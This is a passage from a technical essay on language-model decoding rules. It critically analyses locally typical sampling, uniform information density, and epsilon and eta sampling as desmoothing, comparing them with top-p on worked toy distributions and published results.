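3. Text from language models can lack this property, so enforcing it at every step makes the text more human.

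The first premise is the uniform information density hypothesis, which goes back to psycholinguistic work in 1980. *Is Information Density Uniform when Utterances are Grounded on Perception and Discourse?* (2026) quotes Florian Jaeger's wording from 2010: people who can encode a message in several ways "prefer the variant with more uniform information density (ceteris paribus)". Tsipidi, Nowak and colleagues (2024) explain the reasoning in *Surprise! Uniform Information Density Isn't the Whole Story*. If conversation is a noisy channel with limited capacity, sending too much information causes misunderstandings and sending too little wastes the channel, so the best strategy is a steady rate close to capacity.

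There is good evidence for such a tendency. English speakers, for example, can say "she thinks it will snow" or "she thinks that it will snow". *Expect the Unexpected?* (2026) cites a finding that they include *that* more often before a less predictable clause, which spreads the new information over more words.

However, the second premise does not follow from the first. In an even text, tokens have similar surprisals. In a locally typical text, surprisals stay close to the entropy as it changes. If each token's surprisal equaled the entropy, it would be 0.22 nats in a context like PEAKED and 2.03 nats in one like STEPPED, so the text would be locally typical but uneven. A text with a constant surprisal of 1.1 nats would be perfectly even, but its surprisal would differ from the entropy by about 0.9 nats in both contexts.

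The two ideas coincide only if the entropy stays roughly constant. Genzel and Charniak proposed in 2002 that it does, on average, over the course of a text. Tsipidi and colleagues describe the later evidence as weak, with fluctuations that the principle cannot explain. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) found in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* that the average surprisal of human text under a model stayed constant or fell slightly over about a thousand tokens. But they averaged over 5,000 texts at each position, which hides changes from one token to the next.

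A rule that followed the first premise literally would aim for the same surprisal at every step. An earlier method, Mirostat, comes closer to this because it steers the text towards a target surprisal set by the user. Meister and colleagues present it as an advantage that their rule uses the entropy at each step instead of a target. This makes the rule easier to use, but it also departs from the hypothesis that inspired the rule.

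### Human tokens and the model's entropy

Meister and colleagues tested the second premise, that human words have close to the expected surprisal, on human-written stories, Wikipedia articles and news summaries. They used versions of GPT-2 for the stories and articles and BART for the summaries, and subtracted the entropy from the surprisal of every token. For all three kinds of text, the distribution of differences peaked near zero, which they took as confirmation of the premise.

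The centre of the peak reveals little about how people write. Entropy is expected surprisal, so if a writer's tokens occur as often as the model predicts, the differences between surprisal and entropy average zero in every context. The same is true for tosses of the biased coin, which aren't chosen to suit a listener. Training adjusts a model's probabilities to match human text, so a centre near zero is mainly evidence that the training worked.

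The narrowness of the peak is better evidence, but contexts with only one likely token could also produce it. On PEAKED, which is such a context, 96% of draws have a surprisal within 0.18 nats of the entropy. A text with many such contexts would show a sharp peak near zero even if its writer ignored typicality where there was a real choice. If writers prefer typical words, the surprisal of human tokens should be closer to the entropy than that of tokens drawn by plain sampling in the same contexts. The published figure covers only human text, so it cannot show this difference.

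HEAVY-TAILED is an extreme example of a distribution whose surprisal equals the entropy on average, though no single draw comes within 3 nats of it. The strong token's surprisal is 3.48 nats below the entropy, and each weak token's is 5.22 nats above it. The strong token accounts for 60% of draws and the weak tokens for 40%, so the differences average to zero.

In a companion paper, *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation*, Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022) asked people to rate stories and news summaries generated with several decoding methods. They compared each text's total surprisal with the model's entropy over whole texts, which they estimated from 100 samples per prompt. The totals for human texts and the best-rated machine texts clustered around the entropy, while those for the worst-rated texts tended to be much lower. This is evidence that readers dislike text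 that is too predictable overall. It does not show that they want each token's surprisal to be near the model's entropy at that step, because large deviations in opposite directions can cancel out in the total.

Research on detecting machine-written text gives some independent support for the second premise as a statement about averages. Fast-DetectGPT, a detector analysed in *Local Entropy Fluctuations for Black-Box LLM-Generated Text Detection* (Wang, Rushing and colleagues, 2026), scores a text by how far its surprisal falls below the expected value. It relies on the observation that models, unlike humans, tend to write text that is more probable than the nearby alternatives.

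The match between surprisal and entropy still depends on the model and the text. Mudireddy and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B an article from *Harper's Magazine* and found an average surprisal clearly above the average entropy. For passages from *Alice in Wonderland* and *The Great Gatsby*, which the model had memorised, the average surprisal was below the average entropy. They used only the 100 most probable tokens at each step, adding the actual token if it was not among them. This lowers the measured entropy and may explain part of the gap for the magazine article.

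Instruction tuning, further training that teaches a model to follow requests, can also disturb the match. Cao and colleagues tested models of up to 72 billion parameters and found that tuning lowered the entropy of their output and raised the surprisal of human text. In the largest tuned models, the entropy was too low. They measured entropy on the models' own continuations, so the result does not directly measure the gap between entropy and surprisal on human text, but it suggests that such a model's entropy is a doubtful guide to how surprising human words should be.

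### From an average to a rule for every token

Even if human surprisal equals the model's entropy on average, plain sampling already has this property at every step, by the definition of entropy. Locally typical sampling narrows the spread of surprisal around the entropy but can move the average away from it. On STEPPED at τ = 0.2, all three kept tokens are less probable than exp(−h), so the average surprisal of the drawn tokens, measured with the model's original probabilities, rises from 2.03 to 2.40 nats. A writer whose choices matched STEPPED would use a token outside the kept set 73% of the time.

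Meister and colleagues offer locally typical sampling as a way to compensate for the model's shortcomings, such as poor probability estimates in the tail. The same argument is used for nucleus sampling, and it supports removing very surprising tokens but not very predictable ones.

"Locally Typical Sampling" justifies excluding very predictable tokens on the grounds that probable text carries little information and can bore the reader, and that a repeated phrase carries less information each time. But the rule judges predictability relative to the entropy. As a phrase repeats and the model assigns the next token a higher probability, the entropy and that token's surprisal fall together, so the surprisal stays close to the entropy. The paper notes that where entropy is low, probably only high-probability words fall in the kept set. The rule can discard the most probable token on STEPPED, where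 the model has many plausible options, but keeps the obvious token on PEAKED. If dullness comes from long runs of near-certain tokens, the rule does not directly prevent it.

Uniform information density concerns the choice between ways of expressing the same message, such as a sentence with or without *that*, but the choice of next token often changes the message. A writer who means Donald Trump will not replace *Trump* with another surname just because it is too predictable after *Donald*, but may rephrase the sentence around the name.

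### Later work on uniform information density

Recent research treats uniformity as one pressure among several. Tsipidi and colleagues point out that surprisal always fluctuates within a text, and that writers also want to hold interest, build an argument or follow a convention such as rhyme. In English and Spanish texts, they found that a text's nested structure helps predict where surprisal rises and falls, so some of the unevenness comes from how the text is organized. Grammar also limits uniformity. *Expect the Unexpected?* cites a 2023 study in which real word orders were more uniform than most artificial reorderings, but only linguistically implausible grammars achieved perfect uniformity.

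*The Harmonic Structure of Information Contours* (2025) distinguishes local uniformity, in which neighbouring words have similar surprisals, from global uniformity, in which surprisal tends to return to an average for the whole text. The studies it reviews support global uniformity more strongly. This is a looser condition than a rule for every token, because it allows large departures from the average at individual words as long as they balance out. In this respect it resembles the original typical set more than the locally typical set.

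Some researchers doubt that people aim for a middle level of surprisal. *Surprisal Minimisation over Goal-directed Alternatives Predicts Production Choice in Dialogue* (2026) proposes instead that speakers prefer the least surprising of the alternatives that serve their goal. If so, speakers have no reason to avoid a word for being too predictable.

Comparisons of human and machine text give mixed results. *GPT-who* (Venkatraman, Uchendu and Lee, 2023) used GPT-2 XL to measure how much surprisal varied within each text, across four collections that included output from 35 models. Surprisal generally varied more in human text than in machine text. If surprisal is already more even in machine text, evening it out further would take that text further from human writing.

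In October 2026, Wang and colleagues found the opposite pattern for entropy, measuring how sharply it peaks along a text relative to its average level. Human text had the mildest peaks, and text that models wrote in response to instructions had the sharpest. Both findings can be true, because surprisal depends on the word the writer chose and entropy on the model's uncertainty before the choice. If entropy is steadier in human text while surprisal varies more, the difference between them may well vary more too, contrary to the second premise. This is only a hint, because the two studies used different texts, models and measures. Neither measured how far each human token's surprisal lies from the entropy at that step, which is the distance that locally typical sampling restricts.

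## Epsilon and eta sampling

Epsilon sampling keeps every token whose probability exceeds a fixed floor, ε. Eta sampling uses the same floor when entropy is low and a lower floor when entropy is high. Hewitt and colleagues introduced both rules in 2022. They started from a hypothesis about how a trained model's distribution differs from that of real text, and used it to work out which tokens a truncation rule should remove.

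### Smoothing in n-gram models

The hypothesis comes from n-gram models, which were standard before neural networks. A 5-gram model predicts each word by counting how often words followed the previous four in the training text. If a four-word phrase occurs 50 times and *day* follows it 10 times, the model gives *day* a probability of 0.2. A word that never followed the phrase gets a probability of zero. Almost any new text contains a five-word sequence that the training text lacked, which gives the model infinite perplexity on that text.

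The remedy is smoothing, which moves a little probability to the unseen words. A simple version, which Hewitt and colleagues use as an illustration, mixes the count-based probability c(x) with a uniform distribution:

q(x) = 0.99 c(x) + 0.01/|V|,

where |V| is the size of the vocabulary. The predictions for familiar words barely change, and perplexity is now always finite.

Smoothing makes an n-gram model better at scoring text but worse at generating it. Hewitt and colleagues trained a 5-gram model on 10,000 documents from the Pile, a public collection of text, and generated from it with and without uniform smoothing. The unsmoothed model's text changed topic from drone parts to people who "lived to sing another day", but it read as English from one phrase to the next because every five-word sequence in it had occurred in the training data. The smoothed model started a medical sentence and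 then produced strings like "ruled restrainedcombeblow uncle cowork".

A single draw from the uniform distribution is enough to cause the breakdown. The last four words then almost certainly form a phrase that never occurred in training, so its counts are all zero and the next word also comes from the uniform distribution. This makes the next phrase unfamiliar too. With a uniform weight of 0.01, the first such draw comes after about 100 words on average.

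### A neural model as a smoothed distribution

Hewitt and colleagues argue that training has an effect similar to smoothing, although nobody smooths neural models deliberately. The training loss on each token is its surprisal, −ln q(x), which grows without limit as q(x) approaches zero. Ruling a token out therefore lowers the loss only slightly when other tokens appear, but raises it greatly if that token appears. In the mixture above, with a vocabulary of 50,000, the uniform part adds at most 0.01 nats to the loss on a token and caps the loss at 15.4 nats. Large models also tend to be trained on each text only once, so the text they predict during training is new to them.

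"Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing" distinguishes smoothing from generalisation. As an example of generalisation, a model that has seen *house* in some context may also give *home* a fair probability there, which is a good estimate even if *home* never occurred in that context in training.

Some evidence for hedging comes from studies of individual neurons. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied neurons that lower a model's confidence with little effect on which token ranks first. One such neuron in GPT-2 Small slightly raised the loss when the model's prediction was right, but prevented very large losses when the model was confidently wrong. These neurons shrink all the scores together, which is closer to raising the temperature than to mixing in a uniform distribution.

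Hewitt and colleagues' smoothing model is a mixture. With q\*(x) for a token's true probability in context and u(x) for the smoothing distribution,

q(x) = λ q\*(x) + (1 − λ) u(x),

where λ can vary with the context. The model makes two assumptions:

1. The smoothing distribution is nearly uniform, so u(x) lies between (1 − δ)/|V| and (1 + δ)/|V| for some constant δ.
2. The smoothing weight, 1 − λ, is small, and its upper limit falls as the true distribution's entropy, h\*, rises. The weight never exceeds 1 − λ̄, where λ̄ is a constant such as 0.8, and it never exceeds |V| α exp(−h\*)/(1 + δ), where α is another constant.

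Truncation then aims to recover the support of the true distribution, the tokens for which q\*(x) is above zero. Hewitt and colleagues call this desmoothing. A rule can fail by cutting supported tokens, which reduces variety, or by keeping unsupported ones, which can produce sequences that never occur in real text. Their measure of truncation quality is a weighted sum of the two errors, with weights that depend on which error matters more for the task. No rule that cuts anything can guarantee that it keeps every supported token, because a supported token can have an arbitrarily small true probability, though a high enough probability floor can remove all the unsupported ones.

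It is debatable what the true distribution of a language is. In *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2023), a later paper that Hewitt co-wrote, Finlayson, Koller and colleagues concede that the term is not entirely clear and use the distribution behind internet text instead. *Balancing Diversity and Risk in LLM Sampling* (2024) approximates the support with the tokens that follow a given prefix in a collection of text. This approximation may miss a suitable but rare word because the collection is too small.

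### The absolute and relative principles

For a token outside the support, q\*(x) = 0, so its whole probability comes from smoothing: q(x) = (1 − λ) u(x). The two limits on the smoothing weight give two upper bounds on this probability:

q(x) ≤ (1 − λ̄)(1 + δ)/|V|

q(x) ≤ α exp(−h\*)

Every unsupported token satisfies both bounds, so a token that exceeds either one must be in the support. Hewitt and colleagues turn this into two principles for truncation:

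- **Absolute probability:** do not cut a token that has a high probability.
- **Relative probability:** cut only tokens that are also improbable relative to the rest of the distribution.

The first bound is very low if the smoothing is nearly uniform. For example, it is 0.000006 when λ̄ = 0.8, δ = 0.5 and the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens. Top-p violates the absolute principle because it can cut a token with a probability as high as 1 − p.

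The relative principle is less well justified. The second bound is simple because the assumed limit on the smoothing weight contains |V| and 1 + δ terms that cancel those in u(x). The derivation therefore restates the second assumption more than it supports it.

### Epsilon sampling

Epsilon sampling applies only the absolute principle. Its kept set is

A = {x : q(x) > ε}.

With ε = 0.0009, the rule keeps every token of PEAKED and STEPPED, whose smallest probabilities are 0.002 and 0.01. It keeps no tokens of UNIFORM, because each has probability 0.0001. The usual fallback, generating the most probable token, then arbitrarily selects one of 10,000 equally likely tokens and gives it probability 1.

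Without a fallback for when every token is removed, the result depends on the code. Hewitt and colleagues' published code for eta sampling removes a token by setting its score to −10¹⁵. If an epsilon version of that code removed every token, all the scores would be equal, and softmax would make the whole vocabulary equally likely, even if the model had given some tokens clearly higher probabilities than others.

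Epsilon sampling can also cut too many tokens even when some pass the threshold. With a floor of 0.0009, at most 1,111 tokens can pass, so the rule has a fixed maximum, like top-k. Hewitt and colleagues consider this a serious flaw and advise against using epsilon sampling at all. Flat distributions are often over names, places or things, and the rule would allow only the most common ones.

The rule nevertheless proved useful in machine translation. *Epsilon Sampling Rocks* (Freitag, Ghorbani and Fernandes, 2023) used it for minimum Bayes risk decoding, which draws many candidate translations and selects the one that agrees best with the others according to a quality metric. In human evaluations on four language pairs, epsilon sampling significantly outperformed beam search and every other sampling method tested. One likely reason is that the source sentence narrows the choice of words, so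 very flat distributions are less common than in open-ended writing.

### Eta sampling

Eta sampling combines the two principles. It keeps a token whose probability exceeds either ε or α exp(−h), where h is the entropy of the model's own distribution. Exceeding either is the same as exceeding the smaller of the two, so the rule is

A = {x : q(x) > η}, with η = min(ε, α exp(−h)).

Hewitt and colleagues set α = √ε, which leaves one parameter to tune. They chose this because it worked well in practice, and the smoothing model gives no reason for it. The name refers to the capital Greek letter eta, which looks like the H often used for entropy. The algorithm has three steps:

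1. Compute the entropy h, and from it the floor η.
2. Remove every token with a probability of η or less.
3. Renormalise and draw the next token.

Unlike the usual implementations of top-p and locally typical sampling, it does not need to sort the vocabulary.

With ε = 0.0009, α is 0.03, so the second term removes only tokens with a probability of at most 3% of exp(−h). It determines the floor when

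0.03 exp(−h) < 0.0009,

which means exp(−h) < 0.03, or exp(h) > 33.3. In general, the crossover is at exp(h) = 1/√ε. Below about 33 effective candidates, or an entropy of 3.51 nats, eta sampling is identical to epsilon sampling. Above that, the floor falls in proportion to the effective number of candidates.

| Effective candidates, exp(h) | 0.03 exp(−h) | Floor η | Upper limit on tokens kept |
|---|---|---|---|
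| 1.2 (PEAKED) | 0.024 | 0.0009 | 1,111 |
| 7.6 (STEPPED) | 0.0040 | 0.0009 | 1,111 |
| 33.3 | 0.0009 | 0.0009 | 1,111 |
| 100 | 0.0003 | 0.0003 | 3,333 |
| 1,000 | 0.00003 | 0.00003 | 33,333 |
| 10,000 (UNIFORM) | 0.000003 | 0.000003 | 333,333 |

On UNIFORM, each token's probability of 0.0001 is about 33 times the floor, so eta sampling keeps all 10,000. On HEAVY-TAILED, it still removes all 4,000 weak tokens, so a lower floor does not always keep more tokens.

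A smaller ε moves the crossover to a higher entropy. The crossover is at about 58 effective candidates when ε = 0.0003 and about 22 when ε = 0.002.

### Why eta sampling always keeps a token

Eta sampling needs no fallback as long as α is below 1. The most probable token always has a probability of at least exp(−h), so

η ≤ α exp(−h) < exp(−h) ≤ q(top).

The most probable token is therefore always above the floor when α is below 1. With α = √ε, this holds for any ε below 1. The guarantee fails at α = 1 because q(top) equals exp(−h) in a uniform distribution. The floor can then equal every token's probability, so no token exceeds it.

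By the same inequality, η is never more than α times the top token's probability. At α = 0.03, eta sampling keeps every token that is more than 3% as probable as the top one. It therefore keeps every token that min-p sampling would keep with a floor at 3% of the top token's probability.

### The guarantee and its unknown terms

Under the smoothing model, one floor is ideal for a user who wants no unsupported tokens at all:

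η\* = min((1 − λ̄)(1 + δ)/|V|, α exp(−h\*)).

No token outside the support can exceed this floor, so truncation gives all such tokens zero probability. This is the lowest floor that guarantees this, and raising it could only cut more supported tokens. But the formula depends on λ̄, δ, α and the entropy of the true distribution, which are all unknown. Eta sampling replaces the first term with a tuned value, ε, and the true entropy with the model's.

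Smoothing makes the model's entropy too high. Suppose the true distribution is an even choice among ten tokens, and the model mixes in uniform noise over a vocabulary of 50,000 with a weight of 0.2. The true entropy is 2.30 nats, but the model's is 4.51. With ε = 0.0009, the true entropy would give a floor of 0.0009, whereas the model's entropy gives 0.00033. The lower floor still excludes the noise tokens here, because each has a probability of only 0.000004. In general, though, using the model's entropy in place of the true entropy lowers the floor and weakens the protection against unsupported tokens.

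The tuned values of ε fit the theory less well. Hewitt and colleagues chose ε for each GPT-2 model by its MAUVE score, and the best values for eta sampling ranged from 0.002 for the smallest model to 0.0003 for the largest. Even the lowest value is 50 times the bound of 0.000006 calculated above. If a model's entire distribution were noise, a token would still need 15 times its uniform share of the probability to reach 0.0003.

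So either the noise is far from uniform, or the best floor in practice removes many tokens that belong to the support. Hewitt and colleagues allow for the second possibility and note that a floor that perfectly excludes unsupported tokens may not be the best one for a given task.

### How uniform the smoothing is

The best support for the first assumption comes from an experiment with a known true distribution. LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, trained a GPT-2-type model on 1.5 million sentences from the web and treated its output as an artificial language. They then trained new models on samples of that language and compared the probabilities the new models assigned to whole sentences with the true probabilities. The new models underestimated the probabilities of genuine sentences, especially rare ones, and overestimated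 those of sentences that the researchers had corrupted by repeatedly swapping, deleting, inserting or replacing tokens. Training on 30 million sentences reduced the underestimation but did not remove it.

LeBrun and colleagues concluded that the models spread probability "too uniformly across the space of possible sequences". This broadly agrees with the smoothing model, but the experiment measured sentences, not next-token distributions. Its artificial language also came from a softmax model sampled without truncation, so every token was in the support of the true distribution in every context.

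Measured next-token distributions do not have a flat tail. *A Model-Driven Lossless Compression Algorithm Resistant to Mismatch* (2026) examined more than 100,000 distributions from Llama 3.1 on Wikipedia text. In the middle ranks of each distribution, probability fell roughly as a power of rank, with an exponent of about 1.8. In the same model's predictions for *Hamlet*, probabilities usually ranged from 10⁻² down to 10⁻¹⁰.

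A uniform component would prevent such low probabilities, because it gives every token at least the component's weight divided by the vocabulary size. Llama 3.1 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so if one of them has a probability of 10⁻¹⁰, an exactly uniform component can have a weight of at most 0.000013. The smoothing must therefore be either very small or far from uniform.

Other work describes the shape differently but also finds it uneven. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (2026) reports a tail that resembles Zipf's law, which is also a power of rank. *Top-nσ* (2024) reports that most tokens' scores follow a bell curve. Softmax exponentiates these scores, so the resulting probabilities are uneven. If the scores' standard deviation were 2, a token two standard deviations above the average score would be about 55 times as probable as a token with the average score. *Top-nσ* attributes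 part of this noise to the model having to give even irrelevant tokens a finite score, which is close to Hewitt and colleagues' explanation.

*The Direction of Ignorance* (Liu, Arora and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence about which tokens gain the extra probability. It studied Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Pythia models of up to 405 billion parameters and found that a model falls back on how common each token is in its training text when the context gives little information about the next token. In one test, the model relied less on token frequency when "we can find the" followed "In the Louvre" than when it followed the vaguer "In this world". Larger models generally relied on token frequency less.

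Smoothing that adds probability in proportion to token frequency would weaken the absolute principle. If commas make up 4% of all tokens and the smoothing has a weight of 0.05, smoothing alone gives the comma a probability of 0.002 in every context. That is above a floor of 0.0009, so both epsilon and eta sampling would keep the comma even where no comma could occur. Liu and colleagues' account weakens the principle less, because it multiplies token frequency by the evidence from the context instead of adding the two. Strong evidence against a comma could still make it very improbable.

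A frequent token can also outrank a better one. In a word problem about sharing biscuits, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct ranked a comma first after "There are 4 friends". It continued with the comma, left the host out of the count and gave the wrong answer. The word *invited*, which led to the right answer, had a probability of 16%. When Liu and colleagues reduced the influence of token frequency, *invited* moved to first place. A probability floor could not have made this correction, because any floor high enough to remove the comma would also have removed *invited*.

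Finlayson and colleagues make the same objection to thresholds in general. *Balancing Diversity and Risk in LLM Sampling* agrees that truncation cannot correct such errors, but considers them less serious than the errors caused by a badly chosen cut-off, because most unsupported tokens are in the tail.

### Whether flat distributions are better estimated

Hewitt and colleagues call the idea that high-entropy distributions are better estimated probably their "most tenuous assumption". They give three arguments for it.

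If an n-gram model gives a flat distribution over k words, each with probability 1/k, it must have seen the context at least k times, but it may have seen each word only once. By the Good–Turing estimate, a standard method from 1953, the chance that the next word is new is roughly the share of observations that are words seen only once. If each word was seen once, that share is 100%, so the flat distribution is the one that most needs smoothing.

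They also argue that a model close to the true distribution must smooth flat distributions less, because otherwise they would end up too far from the truth. By the usual measure, Kullback–Leibler divergence, the opposite is true. If the true distribution is uniform over k tokens in a vocabulary of 50,000, and the model mixes in uniform noise with a weight of 0.1, the divergence is 0.105 nats for k = 1, 0.051 for k = 25,000 and zero for k = 50,000. The same noise changes a flatter distribution less, so a model can smooth flat distributions more and stay just as close to the truth.

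The remaining argument is more convincing. GPT-2's flattest distributions follow words such as *The* or *A* at the start of a document, and the training data contains a vast number of examples of what comes next. High entropy in these cases reflects real variety, which a low probability threshold preserves.

High entropy can also mean that the model has little basis for predicting the next token. Stolfo and colleagues found that the higher the entropy of Pythia-410M's predictions, the closer they tended to be to plain token frequencies. Liu and colleagues found that models fell back on token frequencies at the start of a passage, after a sudden change of topic and throughout text whose tokens had been shuffled. For shuffled text, a flat distribution is evidence that the model lacks a basis for prediction. Eta sampling adjusts its floor using only the entropy, so it lowers the floor whether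 or not the high entropy has this cause.

LeBrun and colleagues' experiment gives the assumption some support. They created artificial languages of different entropy by varying the sampling temperature, and models learned the high-entropy ones more accurately. However, the experiment compared whole languages, while the assumption is about different contexts within one language.

Cao and colleagues measured entropy as base models continued documents by plain sampling. Entropy rose steadily as the generated text grew longer, although the models' average surprisal on human text did not. Cao and colleagues suggest that the models sometimes generate a rare token that derails the text that follows, much as in the smoothed 5-gram model. On Wikipedia articles and stories, models with 70 billion parameters were affected almost as badly as small ones. The larger models did better on code.

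If high entropy is partly a symptom of derailed text, eta sampling truncates least when the text has already gone wrong. But its probability floor should also prevent some of the draws that derail text, so how often text derails under eta sampling remains an open question.

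## The tokens each rule keeps, compared on the same distributions

The table shows how many tokens each of the three rules keeps on each of the four test distributions, with their total probability in brackets. The settings come from the original papers. Hewitt and colleagues found p = 0.95 best for the two larger GPT-2 models and gave 0.0009 as a typical value of ε. Meister and colleagues used τ = 0.95 for news summaries and 0.2 for stories.

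| Distribution | Top-p, p = 0.95 | Typical, τ = 0.95 | Typical, τ = 0.2 | Eta, ε = 0.0009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEAKED (6 tokens) | 1 (0.96) | 1 (0.96) | 1 (0.96) | 6 (1) |
| STEPPED (12 tokens) | 10 (0.97) | the same 10 (0.97) | 3 (0.27) | 12 (1) |
| UNIFORM (10,000 tokens) | 9,500 (0.95) | 9,500 (0.95) | 2,000 (0.20) | 10,000 (1) |
| HEAVY-TAILED (4,001 tokens) | 3,501 (0.95) | 3,501 (0.95) | 1 (0.60) | 1 (0.60) |

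On PEAKED, nucleus and locally typical sampling keep only the top token, whose probability of 0.96 meets either mass budget on its own. Locally typical sampling ranks it first because its surprisal is 0.18 nats from the entropy, while the next token's is 3.69 nats away. Eta sampling keeps every token because even the least probable, at 0.002, is above the floor of 0.0009.

On STEPPED, the nine most probable tokens total only 0.94, so top-p also keeps the tenth. Typical sampling ranks the most probable token eighth, so it keeps that token at τ = 0.95 but excludes it at τ = 0.2. Eta sampling keeps every token, since even the smallest probability, 0.01, is above its cutoff.

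On UNIFORM, all tokens are equally probable, so nucleus and locally typical sampling have no basis for ranking them, and each makes an arbitrary cut when it reaches its mass budget. Eta sampling uses a probability floor, which treats equally probable tokens the same, and here it keeps them all.

On HEAVY-TAILED, top-p and typical sampling at 0.95 keep the strong token and 3,500 of the 4,000 weak ones. Typical sampling at τ = 0.2 keeps only the strong token, because its surprisal is nearest to the entropy and its probability alone exceeds τ. Eta sampling also keeps only the strong token, because its floor, 0.00056, is more than five times the probability of each weak one. Eta sampling therefore ties for the fewest tokens here, although it kept the most on the other three distributions.

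### Bands and floors

If top-p or eta sampling keeps a token, it also keeps every token that is more probable. A single cut-off therefore describes either kept set, apart from ties. Finlayson and colleagues treat both as threshold rules, with the threshold explicit in eta sampling and implicit in top-p. For top-p, the implicit threshold is the probability of the last token to enter the nucleus:

| Distribution | Top-p's implicit threshold | Eta's floor |
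|---|---|---|
| PEAKED | 0.96 | 0.0009 |
| STEPPED | 0.03 | 0.0009 |
| UNIFORM | 0.0001 | 0.000003 |
| HEAVY-TAILED | 0.0001 | 0.00056 |

Across the four distributions, top-p's threshold varies by a factor of 9,600 and eta's floor varies by a factor of 300. Top-p's threshold is about a thousand times eta's floor on PEAKED, but less than a fifth of eta's floor on HEAVY-TAILED.

Typical sampling instead keeps tokens whose probabilities fall in a band around exp(−h). If the furthest token it keeps is d nats from the entropy h, the band runs from exp(−h)/r to r × exp(−h), where r = exp(d). On STEPPED at τ = 0.2, r is 1.65 and the band runs from 0.08 to 0.22, which leaves out the top token at 0.40. At τ = 0.95, r is 4.4 and the band runs from 0.03 to 0.58.

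Eta sampling instead uses a fraction of exp(−h) as a probability floor. With ε = 0.0009, it keeps a token if its surprisal is below 7.01 nats or less than 3.51 nats above the entropy. It never removes a token for being too predictable. Its margin above the entropy is fixed, whereas typical sampling widens its band until the tokens inside have enough total probability. The weak tokens of HEAVY-TAILED are 5.22 nats above the entropy, so they fall outside eta's margin, but typical sampling at τ = 0.95 widens its band to include most of them.

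Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Min-k Sampling*, class both locally typical and eta sampling as entropy-based methods, and observe that such methods have seen limited use because the gains often don't justify the added complexity. The two rules are only loosely similar, since both compute the entropy but only typical sampling can discard the top token.

Typical sampling and top-p can keep entirely different tokens even when there are very few candidates. In the toy case, where *all* has probability 0.44 and *the* has 0.33, the surprisal of *the* differs from the entropy by 0.10 nats and the surprisal of *all* by 0.39 nats. At τ = 0.2, typical sampling therefore keeps only *the*, while top-p at p = 0.2 keeps only *all*. Since each rule keeps a single token, both are deterministic at this step.

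Software that assumes a probability floor could get this case wrong. Li and colleagues give a general formula for truncated sampling that selects the most probable token whenever at most one token passes the rule's test. This is harmless for the rules they apply it to (top-k, top-p, min-p and epsilon sampling), because if only one token passes, it is always the most probable one. Applied to typical sampling in the toy case, the formula would replace *the* with *all*.

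### When top-p and typical sampling agree

Meister and colleagues state that nucleus and typical sampling keep the same set when entropy is low. Whether this is true depends on the setting, as a range of values on STEPPED shows:

| p or τ | Top-p keeps | Typical keeps | Tokens in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 (0.40) | 3 (0.27) | 0 |
| 0.45 | 2 (0.50) | 6 (0.455) | 1 |
| 0.6 | 4 (0.67) | 8 (0.90) | 4 |
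| 0.88 | 8 (0.90) | 8 (0.90) | 8 |
| 0.95 | 10 (0.97) | 10 (0.97) | 10 |

The sets have no token in common at 0.2 and are identical at 0.95. Typical sampling's first seven tokens have a total probability of 0.50, and the eighth is the top token, so raising τ slightly above 0.50 increases the kept mass from 0.50 to 0.90. A user who sets τ = 0.6 therefore keeps 0.90 of the probability mass.

Once the band reaches the top token, it contains every token from that one down to its lower edge. It then includes the whole nucleus for p = τ, since the nucleus is the smallest set of most probable tokens whose total probability is at least τ. The two sets are identical unless the top token was the last to enter, in which case the typical set may be larger.

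Typical sampling must keep the top token if its probability exceeds 1 − τ. That probability is at least exp(−h), where h is the entropy, so the top token is always kept when the entropy is below −ln(1 − τ). This limit is 3.0 nats at τ = 0.95 but only 0.22 nats at τ = 0.2. Meister and colleagues' statement is therefore a good guide at τ = 0.95, which they used for summaries. At τ = 0.2, which they used for stories, it is reliable only for distributions about as concentrated as PEAKED. The toy case, with an entropy of 1.21 nats, is an exception at that setting.

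Changing any one rule's setting can add tokens to the kept set or remove them, but it cannot swap one token for another. Raising p takes top-p further down a list sorted by probability, and raising τ takes typical sampling further down a list sorted by distance from the entropy. Lowering ε lowers eta sampling's probability floor at every entropy. On STEPPED, for example, no value of τ keeps the top token without also keeping the next seven.

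Which rule's set contains the other's can depend on the distribution. At the settings in the first table, eta sampling keeps every token that top-p keeps on PEAKED, but on HEAVY-TAILED top-p keeps every token that eta sampling keeps and 3,500 more.

### Eta sampling on a heavy tail

On HEAVY-TAILED, eta sampling keeps only the most likely token, as greedy decoding does, and discards the remaining 40% of the probability. It always keeps at least one token but doesn't guarantee a minimum total probability, whereas top-p always keeps tokens whose probabilities sum to at least p.

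Eta sampling's probability floor depends only on the distribution's entropy. A uniform distribution over 54 tokens has almost the same entropy as HEAVY-TAILED, 3.99 nats, and so the same floor of 0.00056. Eta sampling keeps all 54 tokens of the uniform distribution, because each has a probability of 0.0185, but it keeps only one of the 4,001 tokens in HEAVY-TAILED.

A larger vocabulary allows a more extreme case. Suppose one token has a probability of 0.35 and 50,000 others have 0.000013 each. The entropy is 7.68 nats, the same as for about 2,200 equally likely tokens, and the floor falls to 0.0000139. The floor is still just above the probability of each of the 50,000 tokens, so eta sampling keeps only the top token and discards 65% of the probability.

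Eta sampling keeps only one token of HEAVY-TAILED. This is an advantage if the weak tokens are nonsense, since top-p at 0.95 still selects one of them in 37% of draws, but it removes useful variety if they all fit the sentence.

The result also depends on the tail being flat, which real tails are not. If the 40% were instead spread over the 4,000 tokens in proportion to 1/rank, the most probable one would have probability 0.045. Eta sampling would then no longer be greedy. It would keep 51 tokens with a total probability of 0.80, while top-p at 0.95 would keep about 1,300.

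### Tests on GPT-2

In 2022, Hewitt and colleagues examined what each rule cuts from the distributions of GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model. For a range of settings of each rule, they recorded the average amount of truncation over all contexts, measured by a distance proportional to the removed probability, 1 − Z. They also recorded the entropy that remained after truncation, averaged over contexts whose original entropy lay in a given range.

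Plotting one against the other gives a fairer comparison than the table at the start of this section, where p = 0.95 and ε = 0.0009 may not be equally severe. The plot shows which contexts each rule truncates most when average truncation is the same. Top-p cut low-entropy distributions heavily and epsilon sampling cut high-entropy ones heavily, while eta sampling did neither.

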